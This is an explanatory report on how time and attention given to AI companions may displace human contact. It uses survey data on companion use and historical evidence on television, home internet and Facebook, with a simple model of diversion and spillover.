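# The opportunity cost of human attention and care given to AI companions

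## What time and care given to an AI companion could have gone to

An AI companion is an artificial intelligence system that people use for company, emotional support, friendship or romance. Some products are made only for this, such as Replika, which offers an invented friend or partner, and Character.AI, which offers a large cast of fictional characters to talk to. Many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. Either way, the conversations take time that could have gone to something else. Economists define the opportunity cost of a choice as the value of the best alternative a person gives up. The alternative to an hour with an AI companion might be dinner with a friend, an hour with a parent who can no longer cook, or another hour of television.

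Displacement is a fall in one activity because time or attention has gone to another. A companion that leaves its user's human contact unchanged, or increases it, is a supplement. A third-party cost is a loss that falls on someone other than the user, such as a friend who eats alone or a choir missing a singer.

### Time, attention and care

Time is the easiest of the three to count. Attention is what a person's mind is on during that time. If a man sits beside his wife all evening typing to a chatbot, a time diary would show no time taken from her, even though his attention was on the chatbot. A commuter who chats with an AI while driving alone takes no time from anyone, though the chat may take some attention from the road. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, found that 39% of the American companion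 users who answered a May 2026 poll had talked to an AI when bored or while doing something else, such as driving or preparing a meal. So some companion use takes almost no time from other activities, however much attention it takes.

Care is effort on someone's behalf, such as listening, remembering or turning up. Time is a poor measure of it, because twenty minutes on the right evening can matter for a year. A companion can affect both the care its user gives to other people and the care its user receives from them. The user may console the companion or ask after its day, effort that no friend receives. The user may also bring it troubles that would otherwise have gone to a person. One respondent to the Elon poll cries to the AI "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family". It is hard to say whether the husband is better or worse off, since he has a quieter evening but may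 not know that his spouse is unhappy.

### An accounting rule

The diversion ratio is the share of time spent on a new activity that would otherwise have gone to a given older one. The term comes from competition economics, where it means the share of a shop's lost sales that goes to a given rival. If someone talks to a companion for an hour and would have spent fifteen of those minutes with friends, the diversion ratio for time with friends is 0.25. Because the length of a day is fixed, the ratios for sleep, work, television, friends and everything else must add up to one, as long as the companion is the person's main activity during that time.

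Companion use can also change human contact by routes other than the clock. A shy person who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot may then have it with a sister. Another may get used to a partner who is never tired or bored, and lose patience with people who are. Such later changes are the spillover, which can be positive or negative. Write *d* for the diversion ratio for human contact, *s* for the spillover in minutes of human contact per companion minute, and *m* for the minutes of companion use. Then:

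change in human contact = (*s* − *d*) × *m*

An AI companion displaces human contact when *d* exceeds *s*, and supplements it otherwise. Telling which is the case requires both values, so neither a high *d* nor a story about a user who left the house at a chatbot's urging is enough on its own.

The rule counts minutes, but opportunity cost depends on what those minutes are worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone talks to a companion for 60 minutes a day. A minute of television is worth 1 point to the person watching, a minute with the companion is worth 2 points to the user, and a minute the user spends with a friend is worth 3 points to each of them. When the user stays away, the friend watches television and loses 2 points a minute. Any spillover contact replaces television time for both people.

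| Where the 60 minutes come from | *d* | *s* | Change in contact | User | Friends | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 television, 10 friends | 0.17 | 0 | −10 min | +40 | −20 | +20 |
| 40 television, 20 friends | 0.33 | 0 | −20 min | +20 | −40 | −20 |
| 10 television, 50 friends | 0.83 | 0 | −50 min | −40 | −100 | −140 |
| 10 television, 50 friends, with spillover | 0.83 | 0.5 | −20 min | +20 | −40 | −20 |

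When the hour comes mostly from television, the user gains and the friends lose a little, but when it comes mostly from friends, everyone loses. In the second row, the user is right, on purely personal grounds, to keep talking to the companion, even though the friends lose twice what the user gains. With these values, the user gains but the friends lose more whenever *d* minus *s* lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A user can therefore honestly report being better off even when there is a net loss, because the report leaves out what the friends lose.

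How far this applies outside the example depends on the points assigned. *Social Contacts, Unemployment, and Experienced Well-Being* (2022), which uses the UK Time-Use Survey of 2014/15, gives some support for ranking friends above solitary television. It reports that people generally enjoy being with others more than being alone. Ranking the companion between the two is an assumption. The order could well be reversed for someone whose available company is hostile. A fixed value per minute is also a simplification, since the first hour with a friend in a month is presumably worth more than the tenth.

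### Why friends bear part of the cost

The friends' column exists because company needs two people free at the same time. Jenkins and Osberg (2005), in *Nobody to play with?*, built an economic model in which what a person gets out of leisure often depends on having companionable people around, so each person's use of time depends on other people's. They checked the model against British working couples in the 1990s and found that spouses synchronised their working hours. Hansen, Molana and colleagues (2010), in *Work Hours, Social Value of Leisure and Globalisation*, applied the same idea to a model of the labour market, where an extra hour of leisure is worth more to a worker when other workers take more leisure. Economists call this an externality because one person's choice changes what another person's time is worth, and the chooser has no reason to take that into account.

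Unemployed people have more free time during the week than workers, yet their wellbeing rises at the weekend and falls on Monday in much the same way. *Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim, 2014) found this pattern in two data sets with more than half a million American respondents. The unemployed got about 75% of the workers' weekend lift, according to ScienceBlog, which also reports that workers' time with friends rose from 30 minutes on a weekday to more than an hour on a weekend day. During the week, the unemployed spent most of their extra hours alone, often on chores and daytime television (Medical Xpress, 2014). Young and Lim conclude that time is a "network good", like a telephone, whose value to one person depends on how many others have it too.

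When someone spends Saturday evening with a chatbot, other people have one fewer person to spend it with. This matters much more to someone with two friends than to someone with twenty. If many people do it, the rest find fewer others free, get less out of their own evenings, and find a chatbot more appealing than before. They can end up in a situation most of them would not have chosen, even though each person's decision made sense to that person. Marginal Revolution's *Coordination Failure in Work and Leisure Makes People Poor and Unhappy* (2016) explains how this happens with leisure in general.

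None of these studies concerned chatbots, and the same logic partly favours them. An AI companion is available when other people are not, such as at three in the morning or on a weekday when an unemployed person has no one to see. At those hours the diversion ratio for human contact should be close to zero, because there was little contact to divert. The timing of companion use may matter as much as the amount, and monthly totals do not show it.

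### The size of the budget

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) has the newest US figures on how much human contact there is for AI companions to displace. About 6,100 people aged 15 and over went through their previous day with an interviewer, activity by activity. The averages below are for 2025, converted from hours to minutes.

| Activity | Minutes a day, whole population | Share who did it on a given day | Minutes among those who did |
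|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising and communicating | 35 | 30% | 115 |
| Caring for household members | 29 | 22% | 134 |
| Caring for people in other households | 9 | 8% | 118 |
| Volunteering | 7 | 5% | 131 |
| Watching television | 157 | 74% | 211 |

Socialising, care and volunteering together take about 80 minutes a day, roughly half as much as television. There is no strong reason to expect companions to draw on all five activities in proportion to the time each takes, which would mean about two thirds of the minutes came from television. Researchers on earlier media proposed that a new medium mainly displaces whatever served the same need, and a companion serves the need for company.

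Social time is also more uneven than the averages suggest. On a given day, seven people in ten do no socialising, as the survey defines it, and the other three average almost two hours. The average American socialises for only 35 minutes a day, so could not lose the 50 minutes in the third row of the example, but somebody who sees friends most evenings could. Time spent on care varies with age. People aged 35 to 44 spend 74 minutes a day caring for members of their household, while those aged 15 to 19 spend four. Elon's pollsters found the highest rate of companion use, 38%, among adults aged 30 to 49, a group that includes many of the people who give the most care.

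People were already socialising less before AI companions arrived. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) gives a figure of 45 minutes a day for twenty years ago, and by 2015 it had fallen to 41 minutes. Among 15- to 24-year-olds, it fell from an hour to 35 minutes over the full twenty years. Part of the decline came before chatbots were good at conversation, so companions cannot have caused that part. People may already have had more empty evenings when companions arrived, which would lower *d*.

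The survey records only a person's main activity, so it counts someone who messages a chatbot through dinner as eating. Its "socialising" category covers face-to-face talk and social functions but leaves out shared meals, phone calls and conversation at work. People spend far more time in contact with others than this category shows. The workers in Young and Lim's data, for example, spent three and a half hours with family on an ordinary weekday. The 2025 survey also has no diaries from 30 September to 11 November because of a US government shutdown.

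### How many people, and for how long

Elon's headline figure is that 27% of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users". YouGov interviewed 4,268 people online between 18 and 22 May 2026 to get a sample of 1,000 such users. People qualified if they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, advice on personal matters, romantic chat and amusement. Counting amusement makes the definition very broad. Two thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, and only 20% had turned to it when lonely. Shimabukuro (2026) objects that asking for a limerick about one's cat would be enough to qualify, and that the report does not give the number who qualified on entertainment alone.

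He contrasts it with Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 American adults (2026), in which 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. But the two surveys roughly agree on companionship, since 20% of Elon's 27% is a little over 5% of internet users, close to Pew's 4%. Roughly one American adult in twenty uses AI for company in the narrow sense, and perhaps one in ten for support. More have tried specialised apps. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of adults had tried one, though only 8% called themselves frequent users.

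Most companion users in the Elon survey still prefer people. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued the two similarly. Six per cent said that their bot at times discourages them from talking with other people, and 20% said that it is at times more reliable than friends or family. These answers are only partly reassuring, because they show what people would choose if both were available, and late on a weeknight friends and family may not be. People also often do something other than what they say they prefer, usually because it takes less arranging.

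Use is more common among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It reports that 33% had used AI as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too. Those who used AI for companionship were lonelier on average. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking wanted relationships, which is different from time spent alone. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether it leads to companion use or follows from it. Younger children use chatbots too. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026) reports that most of the children in an autumn survey turned to them for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious.

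Estimates of the time people spend with AI companions vary widely. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave an average of 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, while in 2025 the analytics firm Apptopia put it at almost two and a half hours. In South Korea, Financial News (2026) reports that users spend 13.5 hours a month on the character app PolyBuzz, or about 27 minutes a day, compared with 2.3 hours a month on ChatGPT, or under five minutes a day. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) gives the lowest figure, 3.5 minutes per session on companion websites.

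Much of this spread probably comes from how the averages are calculated. Some firms average only over the people who opened an app on a given day, while a monthly figure spreads each user's hours over thirty days. Someone who spends two and a half hours on an app on five days of the month averages 25 minutes a day. The monthly figure is the better guide to total opportunity cost, while the daily figure better reflects the time spent on a heavy evening. On present evidence, half an hour a day is a fair guess for a regular user of a character app, though a minority spend far more.

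Averaged across the US population, the time spent on companion apps is still small. Americans spent about 580 million hours on them in the first quarter of 2025, according to an estimate from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited by DatingNews. That is a little over one minute a day for each of some 340 million people. Even if all of that time had replaced socialising, it would account for only about a tenth of the ten-minute fall in daily socialising since the mid-2000s. The estimate excludes general assistants that people use as companions, and the total has risen since. But any large effect of companion apps at that date must have been on heavy users and the people around them, and a national average would not show it.

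One of these sources offers a rough diversion ratio. Apptopia tracked Netflix users who downloaded Character.AI, and their Netflix time fell from about 50 minutes a day to about 30 two months later. Divided by two and a half hours a day on the app, that 20-minute drop gives a diversion ratio of about 0.13. The comparison has no control group, and people may try a new app just when they have run out of things to watch. It also leaves some 130 minutes a day unexplained, which would include any time taken from friends.

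### What each kind of study can show

One-time surveys like Gallup's and Elon's can establish how many people use companions, who they are, and whether users are lonelier than non-users. They cannot establish displacement, because lonely people may be more likely to seek company in the first place. Asking users what they would otherwise have done gives a guess at *d*, but people are bad at judging how they would have spent the time.

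A panel study questions the same people repeatedly over months or years, so researchers can see whether a rise in companion use comes before or after a fall in human contact. This is better evidence of cause than a single survey, but it isn't proof. A break-up or a move to a new city can cut someone off from friends and lead them to a chatbot a few weeks later, without the chatbot having caused the loss of contact.

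Random assignment deals with that problem. In a trial that gives access to a chatbot, researchers pick at random who will use it and compare them with people who do not. The difference in human contact estimates *s* minus *d* for the dose and the kind of person in the trial. Estimating *s* and *d* separately also requires a time diary. The result may not apply to devoted users, because volunteers asked to chat for a fixed number of minutes may fit it in at lunch, whereas a devoted user may give it every Friday night.

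A deactivation experiment removes access from people who already use the technology in their own way. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), for example, compared 306 people assigned to give up AI for two weeks with 319 in a control group. Such a trial comes closest to showing what companion time would otherwise have gone to, at least for users willing to stop. Two weeks may be too short for old friendships to revive, or for a habit's slower effects on confidence and patience to wear off.

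Both sorts of trial usually assign individuals, which raises the coordination problem again. Someone who gives up a chatbot while everyone else keeps theirs is like an unemployed person on a weekday, with spare time but nobody to spend it with. The measured gain in contact would then be smaller than the gain from everyone stopping together. Researchers also wouldn't learn what happened to the person's friends unless they questioned them too. Assigning whole friendship groups or school classes would give a better estimate of both the gain from stopping together and the effect on friends, but it would require far more people.

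## What television took time from

Television often reached a whole village or town at once, so comparisons between places include its effect on friends and clubs, which a trial of separate individuals would miss. It also spread fast, from barely one in ten American homes in 1950 to nine in ten by 1959.

### Putnam's case and its weak point

Robert Putnam, the Harvard political scientist who wrote *Bowling Alone* (2000), blamed television for much of the decline in American community life. In *The Strange Disappearance of Civic America*, he cited time diaries showing that between 1965 and 1985 Americans cut their informal socialising by perhaps a quarter and their time in clubs and organisations by about half. He also considered other explanations. Moving house could not be the cause because it had become slightly rarer. Long working hours did not fit either, because the people who worked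 longest watched almost 30% less television than others but gave no less time to organisations.

The growth of television matched the timing of the fall in social capital, Putnam's term for the networks, norms and trust that help people act together. People who watched more television also joined fewer groups and trusted others less, even after he allowed for education, income, age and several other differences. He estimated that the growth in viewing might directly account for a quarter to a half of the fall.

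People who stay at home have more time to watch television, so staying at home may cause the viewing rather than the reverse. A widower whose card club has folded will probably watch more television than before, and a survey would record him as a heavy viewer who belongs to no clubs. Adjusting for income and schooling does not rule this out. Putnam conceded that most of the studies left the cause unclear because they compared different people at a single time.

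Research on children has the same difficulty. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Supports Limiting Television Time for Children* (2006) describes two-day diaries for 2,900 American children aged 12 and under. Those who watched more television spent less time with their parents, but children may also watch more because their parents are out at work. In *How Young Children Spend Their Time*, another diary study, children who spent more time with other people watched less entertainment television, but those who watched more of it also played more. Its authors rejected the simple hypothesis that television displaces other activities.

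Putnam's own data also make the decline hard to explain by viewing time alone. Older Americans watched more television than younger ones but also joined more groups, and most of the decline occurred as people born before the war died and less civic generations replaced them. If television worked only by using up the evening, retired people should have been among the first to leave their clubs. Putnam's account therefore holds only if television changed the habits or outlook of people who grew up with it. In this report's terms, that would be a spillover, which counting minutes would not reveal.

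### Villages behind mountains

To separate the effect of television from the habits of people who like staying in, a researcher needs differences in viewing that are unrelated to sociability. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, found them in rural Java, where most transmitters served the big cities and mountains blocked their signals to some villages but not to others nearby. Olken surveyed about 600 villages and compared those within the same district, typically about 33 kilometres across, adjusting for altitude, distance from towns and other geographic features.

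The comparison is fair only if villages with good reception were otherwise similar to those without it. Olken checked this using a 1990 census of villages, taken before private television reached them. Once he excluded two subdistricts with extreme reception, the number of channels was not clearly related to the presence of mosques, schools, sports clubs or youth groups in 1990.

Java was also a good place to look for declines in group participation because its villages had so many groups. The average village had 179, or one for every 15 adults, including Koran study groups, neighbourhood associations, work parties that mended paths, and savings clubs. Olken's team asked the head of each hamlet to list every group and how many people came, and separately asked villagers what they had attended.

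| Outcome in Java | Effect of one extra channel | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Television viewing | +7 minutes a day | 125 minutes |
| Radio listening | +7 minutes a day | 56 minutes |
| Groups in the village | −7% | 179 |
| Meetings per adult in three months, from hamlet heads | −11% | 11 |
| Meetings per adult in three months, from villagers | −4% (not statistically significant) | 23 |
| Villagers who say that people in general can be trusted | −4 percentage points | 25% |

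The table includes radio because the same mountains block both television and radio signals, so Olken could not separate the two. The hamlet heads' and villagers' answers about attendance appear to conflict mostly because the two groups start from different totals. In both sets of answers, an extra channel is associated with roughly one fewer meeting per adult every three months. Over the same period, the additional viewing and listening comes to about 21 hours.

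These figures give a rough diversion ratio, the hours of group meetings villagers gave up for each extra hour of television or radio. Olken calculated it as 0.14 to 0.16 in an earlier draft under the same title (2006). In that draft, each channel added an estimated 9.5 minutes a day, but the published estimate is 14 minutes, with about the same fall in attendance. Adjusting for this lowers the ratio to about 0.1. It could be nearer 0.2 for television alone, since people can listen to the radio while they cook or work and may give up nothing for it. The ratio covers only organised meetings, which are one part of human contact.

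Olken checked whether people had replaced the missing meetings with evenings around a neighbour's television. He found that, if anything, social visits fell too, though not reliably in every version of the analysis. The fall was strongest for visits to and from households without a television. He suggests that set owners increasingly preferred staying in to visiting neighbours who had none. If so, people who were not watching lost some company too.

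Olken repeated the test for the rest of rural Indonesia, using the arrival of private television. Before 1993, almost everyone outside the largest cities could receive only the state channel. By 2003, private stations had spread unevenly, and group membership had fallen more in the places that gained more channels. Each extra channel lowered the share of people who had taken part in any of six kinds of group by 2.4 percentage points, from a little over half. When he used only the differences in reception that a physical model of the terrain predicted, the estimate rose to 8 points.

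This second test is weaker than it looks because it relies on village heads' reports of which channels their village could receive. When Olken used such reports for his Javanese villages, they predicted neither viewing time nor the number of groups. He attributes this to the survey question, which asked whether a village could receive a channel at all rather than clearly enough to watch. He may be right, but the case depends mainly on the Javanese villages.

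### A Canadian town before and after

The only causal evidence Putnam could cite came from a town in British Columbia. Its 658 residents had petitioned for television, but the deep valley they lived in blocked the signal, according to McMillen's documentary comic *The Town Without Television, Part 1*. In 1973 the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams learned that the town was about to get a signal. She and her colleagues called it Notel and studied it just before television arrived and again two years later. They compared it with two similar towns: Unitel, which already had the public channel CBC, and Multitel, which had CBC and three American networks.

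The full results appear in *The Impact of Television* (1986), edited by Williams, who had described them earlier in *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*, a conference volume edited by Steinbring and Granzberg (1980). To measure community life, her team listed every public place and event in each town over the past year, from the curling tournament to a particular funeral, and residents ticked the ones they had taken part in. Among the 481 people who answered both times, the average number ticked fell from 65.3 to 50.2 in Notel, from 50.1 to 46.6 in Unitel, and from 44.7 to 41.2 in Multitel. The average fell by 3.5 in both comparison towns. Subtracting that from Notel's drop leaves a loss of 11.6, about 18% of its starting average.

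The median resident of Notel went from no television to 25 hours a week, a far bigger change than gaining one more channel in Java. Sport lost the most participants. People over 55 had been much more active than people their age in the other towns, but after television arrived they dropped out of community activities sharply, as their counterparts elsewhere already had. Williams and her co-author Gordon Handford pointed out that younger residents may then have seen less of them, which would be a loss to the young as well.

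One town is a small sample. Notel also began with the highest participation of the three, and unusually high figures tend to fall back towards the average, so some of its decline might have happened without television. A road to Unitel improved at about the same time. The list of activities included shops and a motel, and a recession cut visits to businesses everywhere. The study yields no diversion ratio because the team counted kinds of activity rather than hours. It is still useful because the team observed the same people before and after television arrived, in a town that had lacked it by accident, and found a fall in participation, as Olken did thirty years later on the other side of the world.

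### What disappeared with the meetings

The number of activities in Notel barely changed, from 271 to 279, but in Java there were fewer groups where reception was better. This may be because Notel had had television for only two years, while private channels had been spreading in Indonesia for about ten. A club can continue for a while with half-empty meetings before someone decides to stop holding them. Members who never cared for television then lose the club too, which is the coordination problem from the previous section on the scale of a village.

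In Java, many groups run a rotating savings fund, in which each member pays in at every meeting and members take turns collecting the pot. An extra television channel was associated with 14% fewer of these savings clubs. The amount paid in at each meeting stayed the same, so the village as a whole put less into them. A club needs enough members who attend reliably, so a villager whose club has closed can't replace it just by watching less television.

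Other losses mattered less than Putnam's theory would suggest. He had argued in earlier work that places with weak civic life get worse government. Olken could test this directly because all of his Javanese villages were building a road with public money. His staff sat in on the planning and accounting meetings, and engineers later dug samples out of the roads to estimate what each had really cost. Attendance at the meetings was about 3% lower for each extra television channel. But as many people spoke, they raised corruption as often, and no more money went missing, while some versions of the analysis found that less did. The people who stayed home may have been those who would not have spoken anyway. Lower attendance apparently did little harm to the road projects, though it may have mattered to the people who would have spent that time together.

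Trust also fell, which lost time alone does not obviously explain. Trust in people from the same village dropped by five percentage points for each extra channel, while trust in immediate neighbours hardly changed. Villagers may have become warier because they met less or because of what they watched, and Olken's method cannot distinguish the two. Either would be a negative spillover, and lower trust could in turn keep people away from meetings, so the ratio of 0.1 probably includes some spillover as well as pure displacement.

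### Voting

Voting takes so little time that watching television could hardly crowd it out, which makes turnout a good test of television's other effects. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow compared American cities that got television at different times. Turnout fell after television arrived, by enough to explain between a quarter and a half of the national decline since the 1950s. He argues that people knew less about politics because they switched from newspapers and radio, which covered it more fully. The drop was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered closely and television mostly ignored.

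If that is right, the effect should depend on what was on. Norway's state broadcaster seems to have had the opposite effect. PoliSciData's *TV Boosts Votes?* describes work in which Rune Sørensen compared municipalities that got television at different times in the 1960s and 1970s and found that it raised both political interest and turnout. Public ownership doesn't fully explain this, though, because Bühler and a co-author found in another setting that television lowered turnout only in districts with public television. They also found that politicians from districts with private stations did more for their constituents in parliament, and concluded that relevant content holds politicians to account.

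When a new medium replaces an activity, people may also lose benefits that the activity provided incidentally. People who gave up the newspaper for comedy shows presumably wanted entertainment, but they lost the newspaper's council news. Friends who talk to each other learn that someone is ill or get invited somewhere. An AI companion could satisfy the wish to talk without providing such news or invitations.

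### Which activities gave way

Gentzkow's explanation depends on television having replaced other media first. Hilde Himmelweit, A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince had given a reason to expect this in *Television and the Child* (1958), a study of English children as television sets were spreading. Under their hypothesis of functional similarity, television displaces activities that serve the same needs less well. A child who listened to radio serials for excitement would drop them for television, while a child who played football for exercise would have less reason to stop.

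South Africa's government kept television out until 1976, which allowed a late test of the displacement hypothesis. *Reconsidering the Displacement Hypothesis*, by Diana Mutz, Donald Roberts and D. P. van Vuuren (1993), used surveys of schoolchildren from before and after television arrived. Television cut into radio, cinema and reading more than into activities less like it, as the hypothesis predicts.

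Adults' time diaries show the same ordering. The Multinational Time-Budget Research Project collected diaries in twelve countries in 1965, when many households still had no television. People with television spent about 60% less time on the radio than people without it, about half as much time at the cinema, and 30% less on books and magazines. But those activities had never filled many hours, so cutting back on them freed only about two and a half of the ten hours a week that owners spent on television. Another two and a half came from socialising away from home and the travel it required, partly offset by more visiting at home. Around four came from sleep, grooming, gardening and laundry. These figures are rough, because owners and non-owners surely differed in other ways. Taken at face value, the diversion ratio was about 0.25 for other media and nearly the same for social life outside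 the home.

Functional similarity is therefore best read as a prediction about which activities will shrink by the largest percentage, whereas the diversion ratio also depends on how much time they took to begin with. For example, a companion user might chat for 30 minutes a day and otherwise have the average American's day, with 35 minutes of socialising and 157 of television. If the companion cut socialising by 20% and television by 10%, socialising would lose 7 minutes and television nearly 16, giving diversion ratios of 0.23 and 0.52. More than half of the chat time would come from television, even though socialising fell by twice the percentage. Apptopia's ratio of 0.13 for Netflix viewers who took up Character.AI is therefore compatible with functional similarity being either true or false.

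The results from Java fit the hypothesis less well. Groups such as path-mending crews and school committees shrank most, though their work has little in common with watching a soap opera. Attendance at religious groups did not measurably change. The hypothesis no longer predicts anything if similarity can be judged after the results are known, for example by counting the committees as entertainment. A simpler reading is that people gave up whatever they felt least obliged to do. That would also explain the findings on gardening and laundry, which people don't do for excitement.

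### A medium that answers

Unlike television, an AI companion replies to what its user writes and asks questions of its own, and many companions remember earlier conversations. Functional similarity therefore predicts that companions will reduce conversation between people by a larger percentage than television did. The largest reductions should be in the activities most like typing to a companion, such as long message threads with a friend or calls to talk over a bad day. Football practice and shared meals should be less affected.

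The prediction could fail if people are better company than AI companions. Himmelweit and her colleagues expected a new activity to displace an old one only when it served the same need better, and most companion users in the Elon survey still preferred talking to friends and family. But how well an activity serves a need also depends on how much effort it takes. The Javanese villagers who stayed in may well have enjoyed their meetings more than television, but going to them took more effort.

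An AI companion might also take time mainly from television. Some people turn on the television to have voices in the room, and for them a chatbot would replace it. Their social contact would then fall little, because television replaced company in that part of the evening decades ago.

Talking to a machine may also make people want to talk more. Putnam observed that people who do more of one leisure activity tend to do more of others. For example, people who listen to a lot of classical music are more likely than others to go to baseball games. He thought television was the main exception. AI companions could resemble music in this respect, particularly for shy users who gain some practice at talking.

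If the simpler reading of the Javanese results is correct, an activity's similarity to AI companionship matters less than how obliged people feel to do it. Companions would then take time from loosely arranged activities of every kind, including some, like a residents' association, that no chatbot resembles. People would drop unplanned phone calls but keep weekly dinners with a friend who would be hurt if they cancelled.

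Time diaries from a randomised trial could separate these possibilities. If companion use reduced television or gaming by at least as large a percentage as conversation, the functional similarity hypothesis would have failed in the case where it should work best. The diaries would have to record messages and phone calls as well as meetings in person, because the hypothesis predicts that messages and calls would be displaced first.

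## Internet access and Facebook: what happened when people gained them or gave them up

Unlike television, the home internet gave people someone to talk to. On a typical day in 2000, more than 90% of the Americans who went online sent or received email, according to a survey cited in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001). In that respect, the internet is closer to an AI companion than television is. But there was usually a person at the other end, so an hour online could either replace human contact or consist of it.

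### The internet paradox

In 1995 and 1996, a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access. Software logged their time online, and the families answered surveys before they started and again in May 1997. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 of the households. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families. Their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and had more symptoms of depression. The team called this a paradox because people had mostly used the internet to communicate, which usually does them good. According to *The Impact of Internet use*, the findings made national headlines.

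The study had no control group. Kraut's team compared heavier users with lighter ones and adjusted for how lonely or depressed each person had been at the start, but a family quarrel during the year could still have caused someone both to talk less at home and to spend more time online.

The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, when they had been online for two to three years. Most of the harm had gone. Family communication, the size of people's social circles and loneliness no longer varied with internet use. Depressive symptoms, which had risen with use in the first period, fell with use in the second. Only stress still rose with use. The journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, followed in 2002.

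Kiesler and colleagues also recruited 446 people from Pittsburgh-area households that had just bought a computer or a television. This time they tried to run an experiment, offering free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and $225 to the rest. Within six months, 84% of those given the money had gone online, as had 94% of those offered free service, so the researchers compared heavier and lighter users instead. Over the year, people who used the internet more saw slightly more of their friends and family in person, and their social circles grew. As households got access, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television.

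These averages combined opposite results for extraverts, whose loneliness fell with internet use, and introverts, whose loneliness rose. This favoured "rich get richer", one of two hypotheses the researchers had set out beforehand, which held that sociable people would gain most because they already had friends to write to and the skill to make more. The other hypothesis, "social compensation", was that people with few friends would gain most because they could find company online that they lacked nearby.

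The hope that AI companions will help isolated people most is a version of the social compensation idea. The Pittsburgh results are only partial evidence against it, because a chatbot replies even to people without friends or social skills. But introverts could still be worse off even if the average user benefits, as happened in Pittsburgh.

### Why the harm may have faded

The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. When the first families went online, few of their relatives and friends could receive an email, so they were more likely to talk to strangers. Three years later, they could email more of the people they knew. The services had also improved, and the families had had time to get used to them. Kiesler and colleagues thought the changing internet probably mattered more than differences between their two groups of participants,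 but following the same families could not show whether the internet or the families had changed.

Early findings on a new medium can go out of date within three years. Chatbots change faster than the internet did in the 1990s, so a trial from early 2025 describes products that hardly anyone uses now. But there is no good reason to expect any early harm from AI companions to fade in the same way. The internet may have become better for people's social lives because their friends joined it, whereas a user can't reach friends by talking to a chatbot, even if those friends have AI companions too. Any improvement would have to come from better design or from users learning when to stop.

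### Broadband in Germany and Britain

By the 2000s, economists had found engineering accidents that gave some households broadband and left others without it, much as Java's mountains had done with television. After reunification, the German telephone company wired parts of East Germany with a fibre-optic system that later proved incompatible with DSL, the standard broadband technology. Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann (2014), in *Surfing Alone?*, used this mistake to estimate broadband's effect on people's social lives. They found no evidence that it reduced social ties, and if anything, children with broadband at home took part in more social activities.

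In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) studied Britain, where broadband slowed with distance from the local telephone exchange. Engineers had laid out the exchanges in the 1930s, decades before the internet. People whose location gave them faster connections cut back on civic and political activity, such as volunteering and party membership, but their contact with family and friends did not measurably change.

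The studies probably disagree partly because they cover different periods. The German comparison ends in 2008, before most people had smartphones or streamed television, while the British data run well into the 2010s. A household that got DSL in 2005 gained email and web pages, but one that got faster broadband ten years later could stream as many films as it wanted. The studies also measured different things, since the Germans without DSL could still use slow dial-up, whereas the British study was mostly about speed.

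The findings are more consistent for friends and family. Broadband did not noticeably reduce the time people spent with them in either country. Participation in organised groups fell in Britain, as it had in Java. A committee meeting takes a whole evening, and the others can usually manage if one member is absent.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Natural experiments show what happened in places that gained a medium. To learn what individual users do without one, researchers have paid them to give it up. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known of these deactivation experiments, which took place before the US midterm elections of November 2018.

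The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements that offered $30 for a study of "internet browsing" and did not mention giving anything up. Facebook showed the advertisements to 1.9 million people, and 2,743 got as far as being asked for the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks. A computer had already drawn an offer for each person. Anyone whose offer exceeded the amount they named got the full offer and had to deactivate their account, while the others kept theirs. Participants therefore could not raise their payment by naming more than their true minimum, and doing so risked losing an offer they would have been glad to accept.

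Almost all the offers were randomly set at either $102 or nothing. The researchers analyzed only the 61% of people who had asked for less than $102. Of these 1,661 people, the 580 who were offered $102 formed the treatment group, and the other 1,081 were the controls. The team checked participants' public profile pages several times a day and found the treatment group's accounts inactive on 90% of checks. The design excludes the 39% who wanted more money, presumably including many of the people most attached to Facebook. An experiment that paid people to give up an AI companion would miss the most devoted users for the same reason, and those users may be giving up the most human contact.

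Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People also reported spending less time on other social media and the rest of the internet. They spent more time watching television alone (up 0.17 standard deviations, or SD), on other solitary activities away from the internet (up 0.25 SD), and with friends and family (up 0.16 SD). They also did slightly more kinds of social activity, mainly going out to dinner, getting together with friends and seeing their parents.

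Giving up Facebook did not clearly change how many friends people could name whom they had met in the past week. Perhaps they spent longer with the same people, which would matter a good deal to a spouse but add no names to the list. They may also have overestimated how sociable they had become because they knew they had given up Facebook. The researchers asked people to rate on a five-point scale whether they had spent more or less time than usual on each activity, so nobody can convert the answers into minutes or calculate a diversion ratio.

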